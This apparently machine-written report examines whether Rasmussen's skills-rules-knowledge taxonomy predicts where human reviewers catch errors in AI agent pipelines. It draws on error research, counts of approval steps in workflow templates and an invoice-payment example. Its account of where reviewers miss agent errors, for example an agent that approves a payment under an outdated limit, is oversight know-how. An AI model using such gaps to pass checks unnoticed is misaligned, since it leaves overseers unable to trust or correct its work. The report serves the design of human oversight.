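# Placing human review in AI agent pipelines by the kind of thinking each step requires

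## What are the three kinds of behaviour, and what is a human checkpoint?

The skills, rules and knowledge (SRK) taxonomy sorts what people do at work by the kind of thinking it takes. Its best-known account is *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, a 1983 paper by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer at the Risø National Laboratory. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that runs without conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour applies a known rule to a familiar situation. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how things work, and people fall back on it when no rule fits.

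Rasmussen's taxonomy is much older than the AI agents to which some people now want to apply it. An AI agent here means a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that carries out a task in several steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a database and acting on the results. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide at which steps a person should check the work before the agent continues. One suggestion is to use the taxonomy to choose those steps, so that people review the ones that require reasoning and machines handle the rest. That only makes sense if the taxonomy predicts where reviewers catch errors, and judging whether it does requires knowing fairly exactly what Rasmussen meant.

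### Skill, rule and knowledge

Rasmussen came to the subject after designing a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studying how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). He wanted control panels that suited the way skilled operators actually work. A kitchen works equally well as an example, and a cookbook recipe is one of his own illustrations of a rule.

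Someone who bakes often can crack eggs and fold in flour while talking about something else. This is skill-based behaviour. Once the baker intends to do something, the action runs smoothly and automatically, and the baker would struggle to explain how they do it. Rasmussen points out that the senses are too slow to correct rapid movements one error at a time. Such movements depend on feedforward control, in which an internal model of the surroundings shapes the movement in advance.

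A baker follows a stored rule to put practised actions in order: cream the butter and sugar, add the eggs, bake for forty minutes, and take the cake out when a skewer comes out clean. The rule may have come from a book, another person, earlier cakes, or working it out beforehand. People can report the rules they use, and Smith (2002), in *Rasmussen's (1983) "Typical Levels of Performance" Omega*, turns this into a test that if you cannot explain how you do something, it is skill-based. The goal often stays implicit, since a baker can follow a recipe without thinking about what the eggs are for.

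Then a guest turns out to be allergic to eggs, and the baker knows no recipe without them. The baker now needs to know that eggs bind the batter and help it hold air. The baker has to state the goal, think of substitutes, and test each one, either in the oven or against a mental model of how a cake holds together. Rasmussen calls this knowledge-based behaviour. The name is a little misleading, since following a recipe also takes knowledge. He means knowledge of how a system works, used to make a plan where none exists.

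People also use information differently at each level, as what Rasmussen calls signals, signs and symbols. The drag of the batter on the spoon is a *signal*, a continuous quantity that steers the hand and has no further meaning. A clean skewer is a *sign*, which triggers an action by convention or experience. People can use signs to select a rule, but to work out a new rule or predict how an unfamiliar situation will develop, they need *symbols*, which stand for properties of the system. A baker who works out from a dark crust and a wet skewer that the oven is too hot is using them as symbols.

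For Rasmussen, whether the skewer is one or the other depends on the intentions and expectations of the person looking at it. He illustrates this with a flowmeter on a control panel. An operator who keeps the needle at its set point by constant small corrections is reading a signal. An operator who checks whether the valve is open or shut, and then adjusts the flow or recalibrates the meter as the rule for that case requires, is reading a sign. If the valve is shut and the reading is still wrong after recalibration, the operator has to think about the pipes and valves, and may suspect a leak. People can interpret an approval screen in the same range of ways. A reviewer can treat a row of green ticks as a cue to press "approve" or as evidence about what the agent did.

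Moving from signs to symbols is hard. Rasmussen's evidence comes from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. One operator told Congress that he took a high reading to mean there was too much water in the system, because he was interpreting the gauge through the emergency procedure. Another described the crew trying to work out which procedure to follow, when a procedure for what was happening had "not been written, in fact."

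Rasmussen warns that the boundary between the skill and rule levels is "not quite distinct" and that much depends on the person's training and attention. In his diagram of the levels, he adds that they interact and are not alternatives. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, describe how a worker's attention can turn to preparing the next rule while the hands carry on with the present action, and how control moves between levels as skill grows. This makes it hard to label the steps of a process once and for all. Baking a cake, for example, has no fixed level, because the level depends on who is baking and which cake, and it may change for the same person over time.

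### How each kind of behaviour goes wrong

The psychologist James Reason built a classification of human error on Rasmussen's levels. He sets it out in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. The classification starts from what the person intended.

When someone intends the right action but fails to carry it out correctly, the error is a slip, or a lapse if the cause is a memory failure. For example, a baker might reach for the salt instead of the sugar, or forget the baking powder. These errors belong to the skill-based level and tend to happen during familiar tasks. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are strong habits carried out in the wrong situation. He describes a bus driver in Wales who, in 1982, drove a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, and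 six people died.

If the action went as intended but the plan was wrong, the error is a mistake. A rule-based mistake happens when someone misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one, or fails to apply a good one. The baker who bakes a cake for the usual forty minutes in a much deeper tin has misapplied a good rule. A knowledge-based mistake happens when someone has no rule for the situation and has to improvise. For example, the baker misunderstands what eggs do and replaces them with extra milk, and the cake collapses.

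In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment at all makes a knowledge-based mistake. All but the late dose could result in a prescription with too large a dose, and a pharmacist checking it could not tell from the dose alone which kind of thinking had failed. Reviewers usually have this problem because they see only the result, while Reason's types describe how the error arose.

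He also classifies a reviewer's missed defect as a failure of recognition, in the same family as slips and lapses. Reviewers are more likely to miss a defect when they are interrupted, tired or hurried, when nobody expects a problem in that spot, or when they have just found another defect nearby. A reviewer checking intricate reasoning can therefore miss an error through a lapse of attention.

Reason treats violations separately in the next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, where he defines them as deliberate deviations from procedures, usually with no intent to cause harm. He finds them at all three levels. At the skill-based level they are mostly habitual shortcuts, like cutting across the grass in a park, and they are common where procedures are clumsy and nobody punishes them or rewards compliance. Others happen because the job can't be done within the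 rules. British Rail, for example, forbade its shunters to stand between wagons that an engine was pushing together, but some couplings were too short to fasten at any other time.

Safety regulators use the same split between errors and violations. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* takes it from Britain's Health and Safety Executive and applies the regulator's guideline to 55 chemical accidents in South Korea between 2010 and 2017, classing 41 of them as related to human failure. The distinction also fits the review of AI agents fairly well. A reviewer who reads a request carefully and misjudges it has made an error. Approving fifty requests unread, because reading them is tedious and nothing bad has happened so far, is much closer to a routine violation, and better training in spotting errors would do little to prevent it.

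### Agents, pipelines and checkpoints

A pipeline is the series of steps one or more agents take to get a piece of work from request to result. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes one that handles invoices. A user uploads an invoice to Slack, a workplace chat service. Software turns the image into text, and a language model picks out the vendor and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the format of the model's answer, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Clear cases continue automatically. In ambiguous cases, the pipeline posts a message and waits for a person to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid, or archive it.

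That wait is a checkpoint, a point at which a person must or may examine the work before it goes on. (The "skills" that many agent products advertise are something else again: *SoK* (2026) defines them as reusable modules of procedure that an agent can call, and they have nothing to do with skill-based behaviour.)

Checkpoints can sit at different moments, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each position gives the reviewer different information and a different workload. In a plan review, the reviewer reads the agent's proposed steps before it has done anything, when stopping a bad idea is still easy. But the details do not exist yet, so the reviewer cannot catch a wrong account number that the agent will enter six steps later.

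A permission prompt has the opposite problem. The agent pauses before one action, such as a payment or an operating system command, and the user allows or refuses it. The user can see the details of the action on the screen, but the reason for it may be much earlier in the run.

During the run, a human reviewer can watch the work and step in, or the system can run alone and call someone when a trigger goes off. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds unusual behaviour, mounting costs and doubt about what the user wants. Some products hand control to the user. OpenAI's web agent Operator switched into a "takeover mode" so that users could type in their own passwords and payment details, according to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025). This is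 an unusual checkpoint because the person performs the step instead of reviewing the agent's work.

The most familiar form is review of the finished output, where someone reads the report, code or draft reply before it goes out. A sampled audit comes later. An auditor examines a sample of completed runs, often with the trace, the record of the agent's steps and tool calls. This is too late to stop the errors the auditor finds, but the auditor can use them to estimate how many errors the other checkpoints miss.

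Whenever a review happens, *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) recommends giving the reviewer the relevant evidence, the proposed action and any remaining uncertainty, along with the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. The pipeline also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't respond. One publishing pipeline that Tang and colleagues examine sends the model's text to an approver through Slack or email and escalates to a manager if no answer arrives in time.

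### How rare human checkpoints are

Such arrangements seem to be uncommon, at least in the only large collection where anyone has counted them. Tang and colleagues analysed 6,003 public templates from n8n, an open-source platform on which people connect apps, web services and language models in a visual editor. They traced paths from each language model to any external action, such as sending an email, and looked for a human step in between. They found such a step in 167 of the templates (2.78 per cent).

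| What stands between the model and an external action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human step on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| Program logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable language-model step | 372 | 6.20% |

The last two rows have no action for a person to approve. Without them the human share rises to 3.9 per cent, which is still very low.

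A template counted as human-gated if even one path ran through a person, so the figure may overstate the amount of control. But the search may also have missed some human checks, because it accepted only approval steps or explicit phrases such as "wait for approval", and ignored looser words like "review". Tang and colleagues note that a template that saves a reply as an email draft leaves the decision to send with a person. The search could easily miss such a template. The team checked 200 templates by hand and found that the program had read the paths correctly.

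The larger limits come from the workflow files themselves. A file records a design, so it cannot show what the model produced, whether anybody ran the workflow, or whether the approver read the request before pressing the button. Public templates also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, while many working pipelines stay private. *Externalization in LLM Agents* asserts that most production systems include points where a human operator can intervene. That may well be true of production systems but not of n8n templates. The 2.78 per cent is best taken as evidence of what people build and share when nothing requires them to add a human step.

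### The proposal

People have limited attention, so adding checkpoints everywhere doesn't work. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that reviews get worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. It recommends review where human judgement materially affects the outcome, letting routine work proceed on its own within declared limits. *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, from the vendor Atlassian, gives much the same advice, saying that successful teams keep human judgement for "key decisions" and let agents handle the rest.

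The phrase "key decisions" covers both steps that need judgement and actions that are hard to undo, which the SRK taxonomy keeps separate. Atlassian wants approvals on actions that nobody can cleanly undo, but such actions may take no reasoning at all. For example, deleting a customer's records is routine, because a competent worker would do it by skill or by a known rule. Deciding whether an unusual complaint deserves a refund may require judgement because no rule settles it, yet the company can reverse the refund the next morning. A designer who follows the taxonomy would have a human review the complaint, while one who goes by consequences would have a human review the deletion.

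Work in Rasmussen's own tradition also gives some grounds for doubting that reviewers should be placed only at judgement steps. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason wrote that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips, partly because it is not always obvious what a good plan would have looked like. Those reviewers would therefore be looking for the errors that are hardest to detect, and they would see the agent's confident answer and have some tendency to accept it (automation bias). In 1990, Rasmussen and colleagues were sceptical of keeping a person in the loop of an automated plant as a safeguard against rare events, because normal operation does not maintain the knowledge needed to handle them. A reviewer who sees only the hard cases might stay in better practice than a plant operator did, or might lose the familiarity with ordinary cases needed to recognise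 an unusual one.

The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of actual errors at a checkpoint that the reviewer stops or corrects. The proposal under test is to have humans review the knowledge-based steps of a pipeline and leave the skill-based and rule-based steps to machines. This is expected to let fewer errors through than using the same hours of review on other steps.

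## Whose thinking is being classified: the worker's, the agent's or the reviewer's?

The proposal to have people review the steps that need reasoning does not specify whose reasoning counts. A clerk who does a step by hand, an agent that replaces the clerk and a manager who checks the result may each need a different kind of thinking. Solving a hard sudoku takes reasoning, for example, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Checking can also be harder than doing the step, as when a buyer signs for a used car without any thought but would need a mechanic to find out whether it is sound.

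"The cognition a step requires" can therefore mean the thinking a person would need to do the step, how the agent does it, or the thinking a reviewer needs to check it. Researchers have used Rasmussen's levels in all three ways, and each leads to a different expectation about where reviewers will catch errors.

### What a person would need

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people work with automation, has developed the most detailed version of the reading that classifies the worker's thinking. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), she arranges skill, rule and knowledge along a scale of uncertainty, which rises as information becomes scarce or unreliable. She adds a fourth level, expertise, at the top.

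Her examples come from flying. Keeping an aircraft on its heading, altitude and speed is a skill. Looking up the procedure for an engine warning light and following it is rule-based. The captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 used knowledge to decide to ditch instead of trying for an airport. Expertise comes from using knowledge in widely varying conditions, so a pilot who has coped with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same hours without any.

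Cummings considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation, provided that the sensors are reliable, and rule-based tasks possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based tasks, she says a computer can help to organise and filter the data. Where a task needs expertise, she considers human reasoning superior, with the computer as a teammate. She favours automating the bottom level partly because people struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. She would keep people at the top because algorithms use only the variables their designers thought of. She wrote that knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise were, for the time being, "outside the realm of computers".

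Cummings (2018), in *Informing Autonomous System Design*, offers the framework to designers who divide functions between people and autonomous systems. In a workshop talk summarised in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she came close to the checkpoint proposal. She said machines could take over tasks at the lower end completely, with people intervening only when a problem arose, but humans had to be in the loop wherever uncertainty was likely.

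The levels in her scheme blend into one another, and a rule-based task such as planning a route is poorly suited to full automation when accidents or bad weather can upset the plan. She also prefers having people and software work together to dividing tasks cleanly between them. In the Hudson River landing, the aircraft's software trimmed the plane and worked out the best gliding speed while the captain decided where to go.

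The scheme is unclear about what it classifies. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) presents the levels as the reasoning a task needs "independent of who" performs it, whereas for Rasmussen the level depends on the person's training and attention. Cummings classes recognising a stop sign behind some leaves as knowledge-based, yet notes that drivers do it easily. By Rasmussen's definitions, a driver who brakes on seeing half a red octagon looks more like someone applying a stored rule to a familiar sign than someone working out a plan from a model of how traffic behaves. The task was hard for the computer vision of the time, and that difficulty seems to have influenced the label.

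Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to company decisions in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* They would let an AI system inspect the paint on familiar car parts by itself, but expect people to stay involved in choosing the site of a new factory. They base this division partly on Rasmussen's levels, and also on how severe the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. This is a position paper with two illustrations, so it offers no evidence about how well the division works.

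The terms "routine step" and "judgement step" follow the worker's reading as well, since both depend on what a competent worker would need.

### How the agent does it

The same levels can describe the machine. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, treat an autopilot's continuous control of an aircraft as skill-based, and a program that checks conditions and then starts an action as rule-based. Knowledge-based automation would have to keep a model of the world up to date, compare it with its goals, and plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

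Their main example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall. It activated when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this for as long as all three conditions held. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019, the sensor wrongly reported a steep angle.

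Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching that reading from take-off. The aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally, which a stalling aircraft does not do, so someone who knew what MCAS was for would have suspected the sensor. MCAS checked only its three conditions. The pilots could have made the inference, but their instruments did not show the angle, and they had to deal with several other alarms set off by the same faulty sensor.

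They derive four classes of failure from cases like this. They compare the first with skill-based human error and the second with rule-based error. This report adds the invoice examples in the table to show what each class might look like in an agent pipeline.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example from transport | Possible counterpart with invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A component breaks or loses power | A sensor fails | Text recognition returns a blank amount |
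| Design-induced | The system works as built, in a situation its designers did not foresee | A cockpit door opens by itself when cabin pressure drops, and blocks a lavatory door | The agent follows an approval limit that the company has since changed |
| Coordination | People and automation have different information, or people cannot follow what the automation does | A car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver has no quick way to override it | The agent reads a supplier record that the reviewer's screen leaves out |
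| Systemic | Several functions interfere with each other or share a fault | One bad sensor triggers MCAS and a set of conflicting warnings | One misread order number spoils the matching, the coding and the payment |

Van Paassen and colleagues wrote that AI at the time was "by no means really 'aware'" of its context and goals, and that only the skill and rule levels needed considering for current applications. The knowledge had to come from the human operator or from designers who updated the system later. This was reasonable in 2024 for the applications they had in mind, which were aircraft and self-driving cars.

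Language models do not fit the description well, even at the rule level. MCAS checked whether three conditions were true, but a model that has to "accept invoices within 2 per cent of the order" must first decide whether the limit applies to each item or to the total. *Think Before You Act*, a 2026 proposal for governing agents, contrasts this context-sensitive reading of rules with older systems that only execute predefined logic, and argues that it is an advantage because a company can hand over its policies as they stand. The drawback for a reviewer is that the agent may read the same rule differently on two similar invoices, which fixed code would not do.

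### What agents could do by late 2026

The claim that machines cannot do knowledge-based work is out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. No known procedure led to a proof, so the work was knowledge-based by any reasonable use of Rasmussen's term, even allowing for Alpöge's part in it.

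Other results still largely match what Cummings would have expected. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the best configuration, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed only 46 of 168 attempts at physics research tasks. Experts who reviewed every attempt found that the main weakness was a lack of rigour, such as verifying a result by circular reasoning. Missing expert intuition came second, ahead of gaps in knowledge and slips in execution. *RoboQuest* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that search for and test physical objects. Depending on the model, missing evidence accounted for 43 to 46 per cent of failures, wrong decisions for 23 to 31 per cent, and faulty execution for about a fifth.

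But agents also fail at things that people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks that require looking back at a picture several times, such as counting patches of grassland in an aerial photograph or following a tangled rope from one end to the other. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 per cent. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent, and often did not notice when those programs failed. Cummings's scheme can account for some of these failures, because she recommends automating skills only where the sensors are reliable.

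Those tests date from July 2026, and newer models have come out since. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried one of them before its launch and reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", though this is one experienced user's impression. A larger audit from September, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), covered 6,028 runs by slightly older models on hard tasks. Wrong answers and faulty algorithms were the most common failures, but every agent occasionally made trivial mistakes, such as a syntax error or a missing file.

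Some weaknesses are hard to place on the scale. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty understanding what the user wanted, which he calls high intelligence with low wisdom. A human assistant would usually understand the request without thinking about it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard set for employees.

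An agent's ability therefore does not decline steadily from skill to expertise. It can do research-level mathematics and still lose track of a rope. A designer can infer little about whether the agent will get a step right from the fact that a clerk would find it routine.

### What a reviewer needs

Checking is a separate task with its own demands. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to count these demands for drivers. They first listed what a newly qualified European driver should be able to do: 128 skills from a standard for driving tests, 254 rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and 65 knowledge-based behaviours, mainly from documents on advanced driving courses. When the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, the skills fall to 114 and the rules to 250, but the knowledge-based behaviours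 rise to 81.

So the supervisor has less to do by hand and more to understand. The numbers are rough, because every item counts equally and the team inferred some figures where no studies existed. They measure what supervision demands, not how well drivers manage it. *SRK as a framework for the development of training* takes a similar view of people who work with automation, and includes reasoning about whether to use it among their tasks.

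The change went the other way for the Riemann hypothesis, where mathematicians could be sure that the proof was correct before they could follow it. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs checked the logic. People used their judgement mainly on the statement, which experts had examined to make sure it expressed the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. Rubinstein's own machine checks finished on 21 November, but a day later his 265-page guide for human readers was still a draft that relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

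Few business decisions can be checked mechanically, as a proof can, and finding the fault in a long piece of work can be very hard. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could find the step at which an agent's run had gone wrong. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9 per cent of cases and came within three steps in 48.7 per cent. These percentages are for models and do not carry over to people, but a person reading a long trace faces the same difficulty, because an early error spreads through everything that follows.

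### Six steps from an invoice to a payment

Paying an invoice involves very different kinds of steps, and software companies already offer agents for most of them. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents that read invoices, match them to orders within set tolerances, suggest ledger accounts and handle disputes with suppliers.

Suppose a company has ordered 40 office chairs at $150 each. The supplier charges $152 a chair and adds $400 for storage, because the company's warehouse was closed on the agreed delivery day. The pipeline has six steps:

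1. Read the supplier's name, the amounts, the dates and the bank details from the scanned invoice.
2. Match the invoice to the purchase order. A tolerance rule accepts prices up to 2 per cent above the order, so $152 passes.
3. Choose a ledger code. The chairs could be furniture, whose cost the company spreads over several years, or office supplies, which count as an expense this year.
4. Settle the dispute over the storage charge, which no company policy covers.
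5. Write to the supplier with the decision.
6. Release the payment.

| Step | What a clerk would need | How the agent does it | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the fields | Skill | Like a skill: it recognises text in an image | Skill, if the image is next to the extracted fields |
| 2. Match to the order | Rule | Rule, either in code or as the model interprets it | Rule, or knowledge if the rule itself may be wrong |
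| 3. Choose a ledger code | Rule for most purchases | Like a skill or a rule: it follows past entries or a list of accounts | Often knowledge: what the purchase was for |
| 4. Settle the dispute | Knowledge | Like knowledge: it weighs the contract, the messages and the options | Knowledge, and facts from outside the file |
| 5. Write to the supplier | Skill and rule | Like a skill: it produces fluent text | Rule: does the letter match the decision? |
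| 6. Release the payment | Skill | Rule: one tool call once the conditions are met | Rule for the account and approvals, knowledge for the earlier decisions |

These labels suit an experienced clerk and a fairly ordinary company. A new clerk would have to reason about ledger codes that an experienced one assigns without thinking. The agent's column is an analogy, because a language model generates a letter and a legal argument by the same process. The two tasks differ only in how the model uses rules, tools and plans.

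The first step is close to the simple case where the readings agree. A misread amount often makes the invoice's figures inconsistent, and the accounting test *FinBalance* (2026) treats a mismatch between subtotal, tax and total as an error to detect. A misread bank account number does not affect any sum, but a reviewer can find it by comparing the digits with the image.

Matching is more deceptive. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that receives a $45,000 invoice and follows a written procedure exempting invoices below $50,000 from procurement review. The company had lowered the limit to $25,000 without updating the procedure. The supplier's record was also flagged for procurement review, but the procedure did not tell the agent to check for the flag. The order showed procurement approval as pending. The agent saw that the amounts matched and declared the criterion satisfied. This is a design-induced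 failure in van Paassen and colleagues' terms, because the agent followed the rule it had. A reviewer who compared the two amounts would also see a match.

When a rule is unwritten, a clerk may already know it while an agent has to work out what it is. In an invoice-screening task from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the model isn't given the rule for flagging an invoice and has to learn it by questioning the customer. A single step can also require different levels of thinking from the same person. *JobBench* (2026) describes a data-entry worker who reconciles sales orders from three sources before an audit. The worker spends most of the day comparing them line by line, but also has to judge which errors form a pattern, because the audit committee wants to know.

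A wrong ledger code can look like a right one. If the agent records the chairs as office supplies, the code exists, the description is plausible and the books balance. To see the error, a reviewer might have to know that the chairs belong to a larger office refit that the company records as an asset. Feedback from the ledger helps with some accounting errors. In *FinBalance*, forcing models to use that feedback was the only change tested that substantially improved their balance sheets. But checking whether the entries add up cannot detect a purchase recorded in the wrong account, because the entries still balance.

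Everyone has to reason about the storage charge. The reviewer may also need to phone the warehouse to ask whether anyone warned the supplier about the closure. The letter that follows is easy to write and fairly easy to compare with the decision, although a careless sentence could commit the company to paying future storage charges.

Releasing the payment takes a click or a single tool call, so a designer who follows the worker's reading would leave it to the machine. But once the money has gone, the company cannot simply cancel the payment and may depend on the recipient to return it. As with deleting a customer's records, none of the three readings accounts for this, and Marx and colleagues list consequences separately. Checking the payment is also harder than releasing it. A reviewer can quickly compare the account number with the supplier's record, but has to go back through the earlier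 steps to be sure whether the company should pay $6,480 or leave out the storage charge and pay $6,080.

### What each reading predicts about catch rates

Cummings's scheme is about who should do the work, and van Paassen and colleagues' scheme is about how automation fails. Using either one to make predictions about reviewers requires a further assumption.

If we classify steps by the worker's thinking, we assume that people are best at checking what people are best at doing. Reviewers should then catch a larger share of the errors in steps that require higher-level thinking, such as the storage dispute, than in reading the fields or releasing the payment. A new model or a better review screen should not change this order, because a clerk would still need the same kind of thinking to do each step.

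Classifying the agent's thinking ties the catch rate to how the error arose, so two errors at the same step can have very different chances of getting through. If text recognition leaves the amount blank, almost any reviewer will notice. If the agent correctly applies an outdated limit, a reviewer who consults the same procedure will agree with it. On this reading, reviewers should catch most basic failures and few design-induced ones, and the pattern should shift when a new model fails in new ways. A model that misreads fewer invoices lowers the base rate, the share of items that contain an error, but doesn't make the remaining errors easier to see.

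If the reviewer's task is what counts, catch rates should fall as the check moves from comparison towards reasoning. Reviewers would catch errors best in the invoice fields, which they can compare with the image, and less well in the dispute. Classifying steps by the worker's thinking predicts the reverse. The review screen should also make a large difference. Showing "procurement approval: pending" beside the $45,000 order would turn a difficult inference into a simple comparison without changing the clerk's task or the agent.

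Ledger codes are a poor test of these two readings because both suggest that reviewers will catch few wrong codes. The worker's reading suggests this because coding is mostly routine, and the reviewer's because checking the codes often isn't. An experimenter could separate the readings by telling some reviewers what the purchase was for and giving them the company's rule for recording assets. If those reviewers caught many more wrong codes than the others, that would support the reviewer's reading.

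However, a manager who has approved three hundred ledger codes may not do the thinking that the next one requires. Repetition could also make the prediction for reading the fields wrong, because even an easy check fails if the reviewer stops looking at the digits.

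## Did the taxonomy predict who notices which errors in industry?

Long before anyone reviewed the work of AI agents, researchers were sorting human errors by Rasmussen's levels and recording who noticed them. Most of these researchers studied people catching their own errors, but a reviewer has to catch someone else's.

The difference matters because people who make a slip usually know what they meant to do. A typist who meant to write "form" and sees "from" on the screen can compare the two, while a proofreader has only the word and the sentence around it. A mistake may be easier for a colleague to notice, because the person who made it believes in the plan and the colleague never did. A finding about how well people notice their own errors could therefore mislead someone deciding where to put a reviewer.

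### Noticing one's own errors

In *The detection of errors*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*, James Reason expected people to notice their slips and lapses quickly, and to need outside help with many of their mistakes. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reports that Reason averaged the results of three groups of researchers and found that people had noticed 86.1 per cent of their own skill-based errors. A safety reference page, *Human Error Types*, gives the range as 75 to 95 per cent.

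On the same page, 61 per cent of all errors are classed as skill-based, 27 per cent as rule-based and 11 per cent as knowledge-based. But people do far more routine tasks than unfamiliar ones, so any single knowledge-based task is still more likely to go wrong than a routine one. Most errors in a pipeline could therefore come from its routine steps even if each judgement step had a higher error rate.

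A 1984 study by Allwood, one of those behind Reason's average, shows the gap Reason expected. Sixteen people thought aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They noticed 87 per cent of their errors in carrying out a method, which Alexander equates with slips, but only 52 per cent of their errors in choosing one, which she equates with mistakes. They also had trouble noticing steps they had left out. These lapses count as skill-based errors, so Reason's 86.1 per cent combines errors that are easy to notice with others that may not be.

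Rizzo and colleagues, whose 1987 results also went into the average, found a less tidy pattern. They also asked 16 people to think aloud, but while finding and combining items in a database. In one version, the tasks varied in complexity over four sessions. In the other, people looked for a new item in the same record each time. Participants made 1,277 errors in total and noticed 1,097 (86 per cent).

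| Task and type of error | Recognised suddenly | Noticed an odd result | Found by a routine check | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying complexity: slips and lapses | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Varying complexity: rule-based mistakes | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| Varying complexity: knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
| Same record: slips and lapses | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Same record: rule-based mistakes | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
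| Same record: knowledge-based mistakes | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

(The figures for slips and lapses in the same-record task add up to only 96 per cent, so people may have missed slightly more than 5 per cent of them.)

When the tasks varied in complexity, the level of an error made almost no difference to whether people noticed it. When people searched the same record, they missed about a third of their knowledge-based mistakes and very few other errors. The taxonomy was a better guide to *how* people noticed errors. They mostly recognised slips at once, but tended to notice knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd. This could be a problem for plan review, because someone who reads an agent's plan before it has done anything has no results to examine, and so lacks the most common clue to a knowledge-based mistake.

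These were simple tasks that people did alone and at their own pace. But in a 1962 hospital study by Barker, which Alexander also describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, and the nurses noticed none of them. Missed doses accounted for 37 per cent of the errors, and the rest included wrong amounts, extra doses and drugs that no doctor had ordered for that patient.

Giving out medicines is routine for a trained nurse, so Reason's average suggests that the nurses should have noticed most of these errors. Yet Barker estimated that there were about 51,000 errors in a year, and the hospital's staff filed 36 reports. The contrast with Reason's average is probably exaggerated, since the count of errors would not include a wrong dose that a nurse spotted before giving it. But the nurses also had little chance of noticing some errors afterwards. They updated patients' records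 from medication cards, and nobody compared the cards with the doctor's original order again. If a patient then did badly, staff blamed the illness or a reaction to the drug.

In Sellen's 1990 diary study, 75 people reported their everyday errors and how they had detected them. Another person had to step in for only 15.6 per cent of the reported errors. That figure excludes errors that nobody noticed, such as those Barker's nurses made, so we can't tell from it how often people need someone else to detect their errors.

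### Noticing somebody else's errors

The best evidence for putting a second person at judgement steps comes from nuclear power. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) summarises an earlier review of simulated and real plant emergencies. When operators had misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members "who brought a fresh point of view into the situation".

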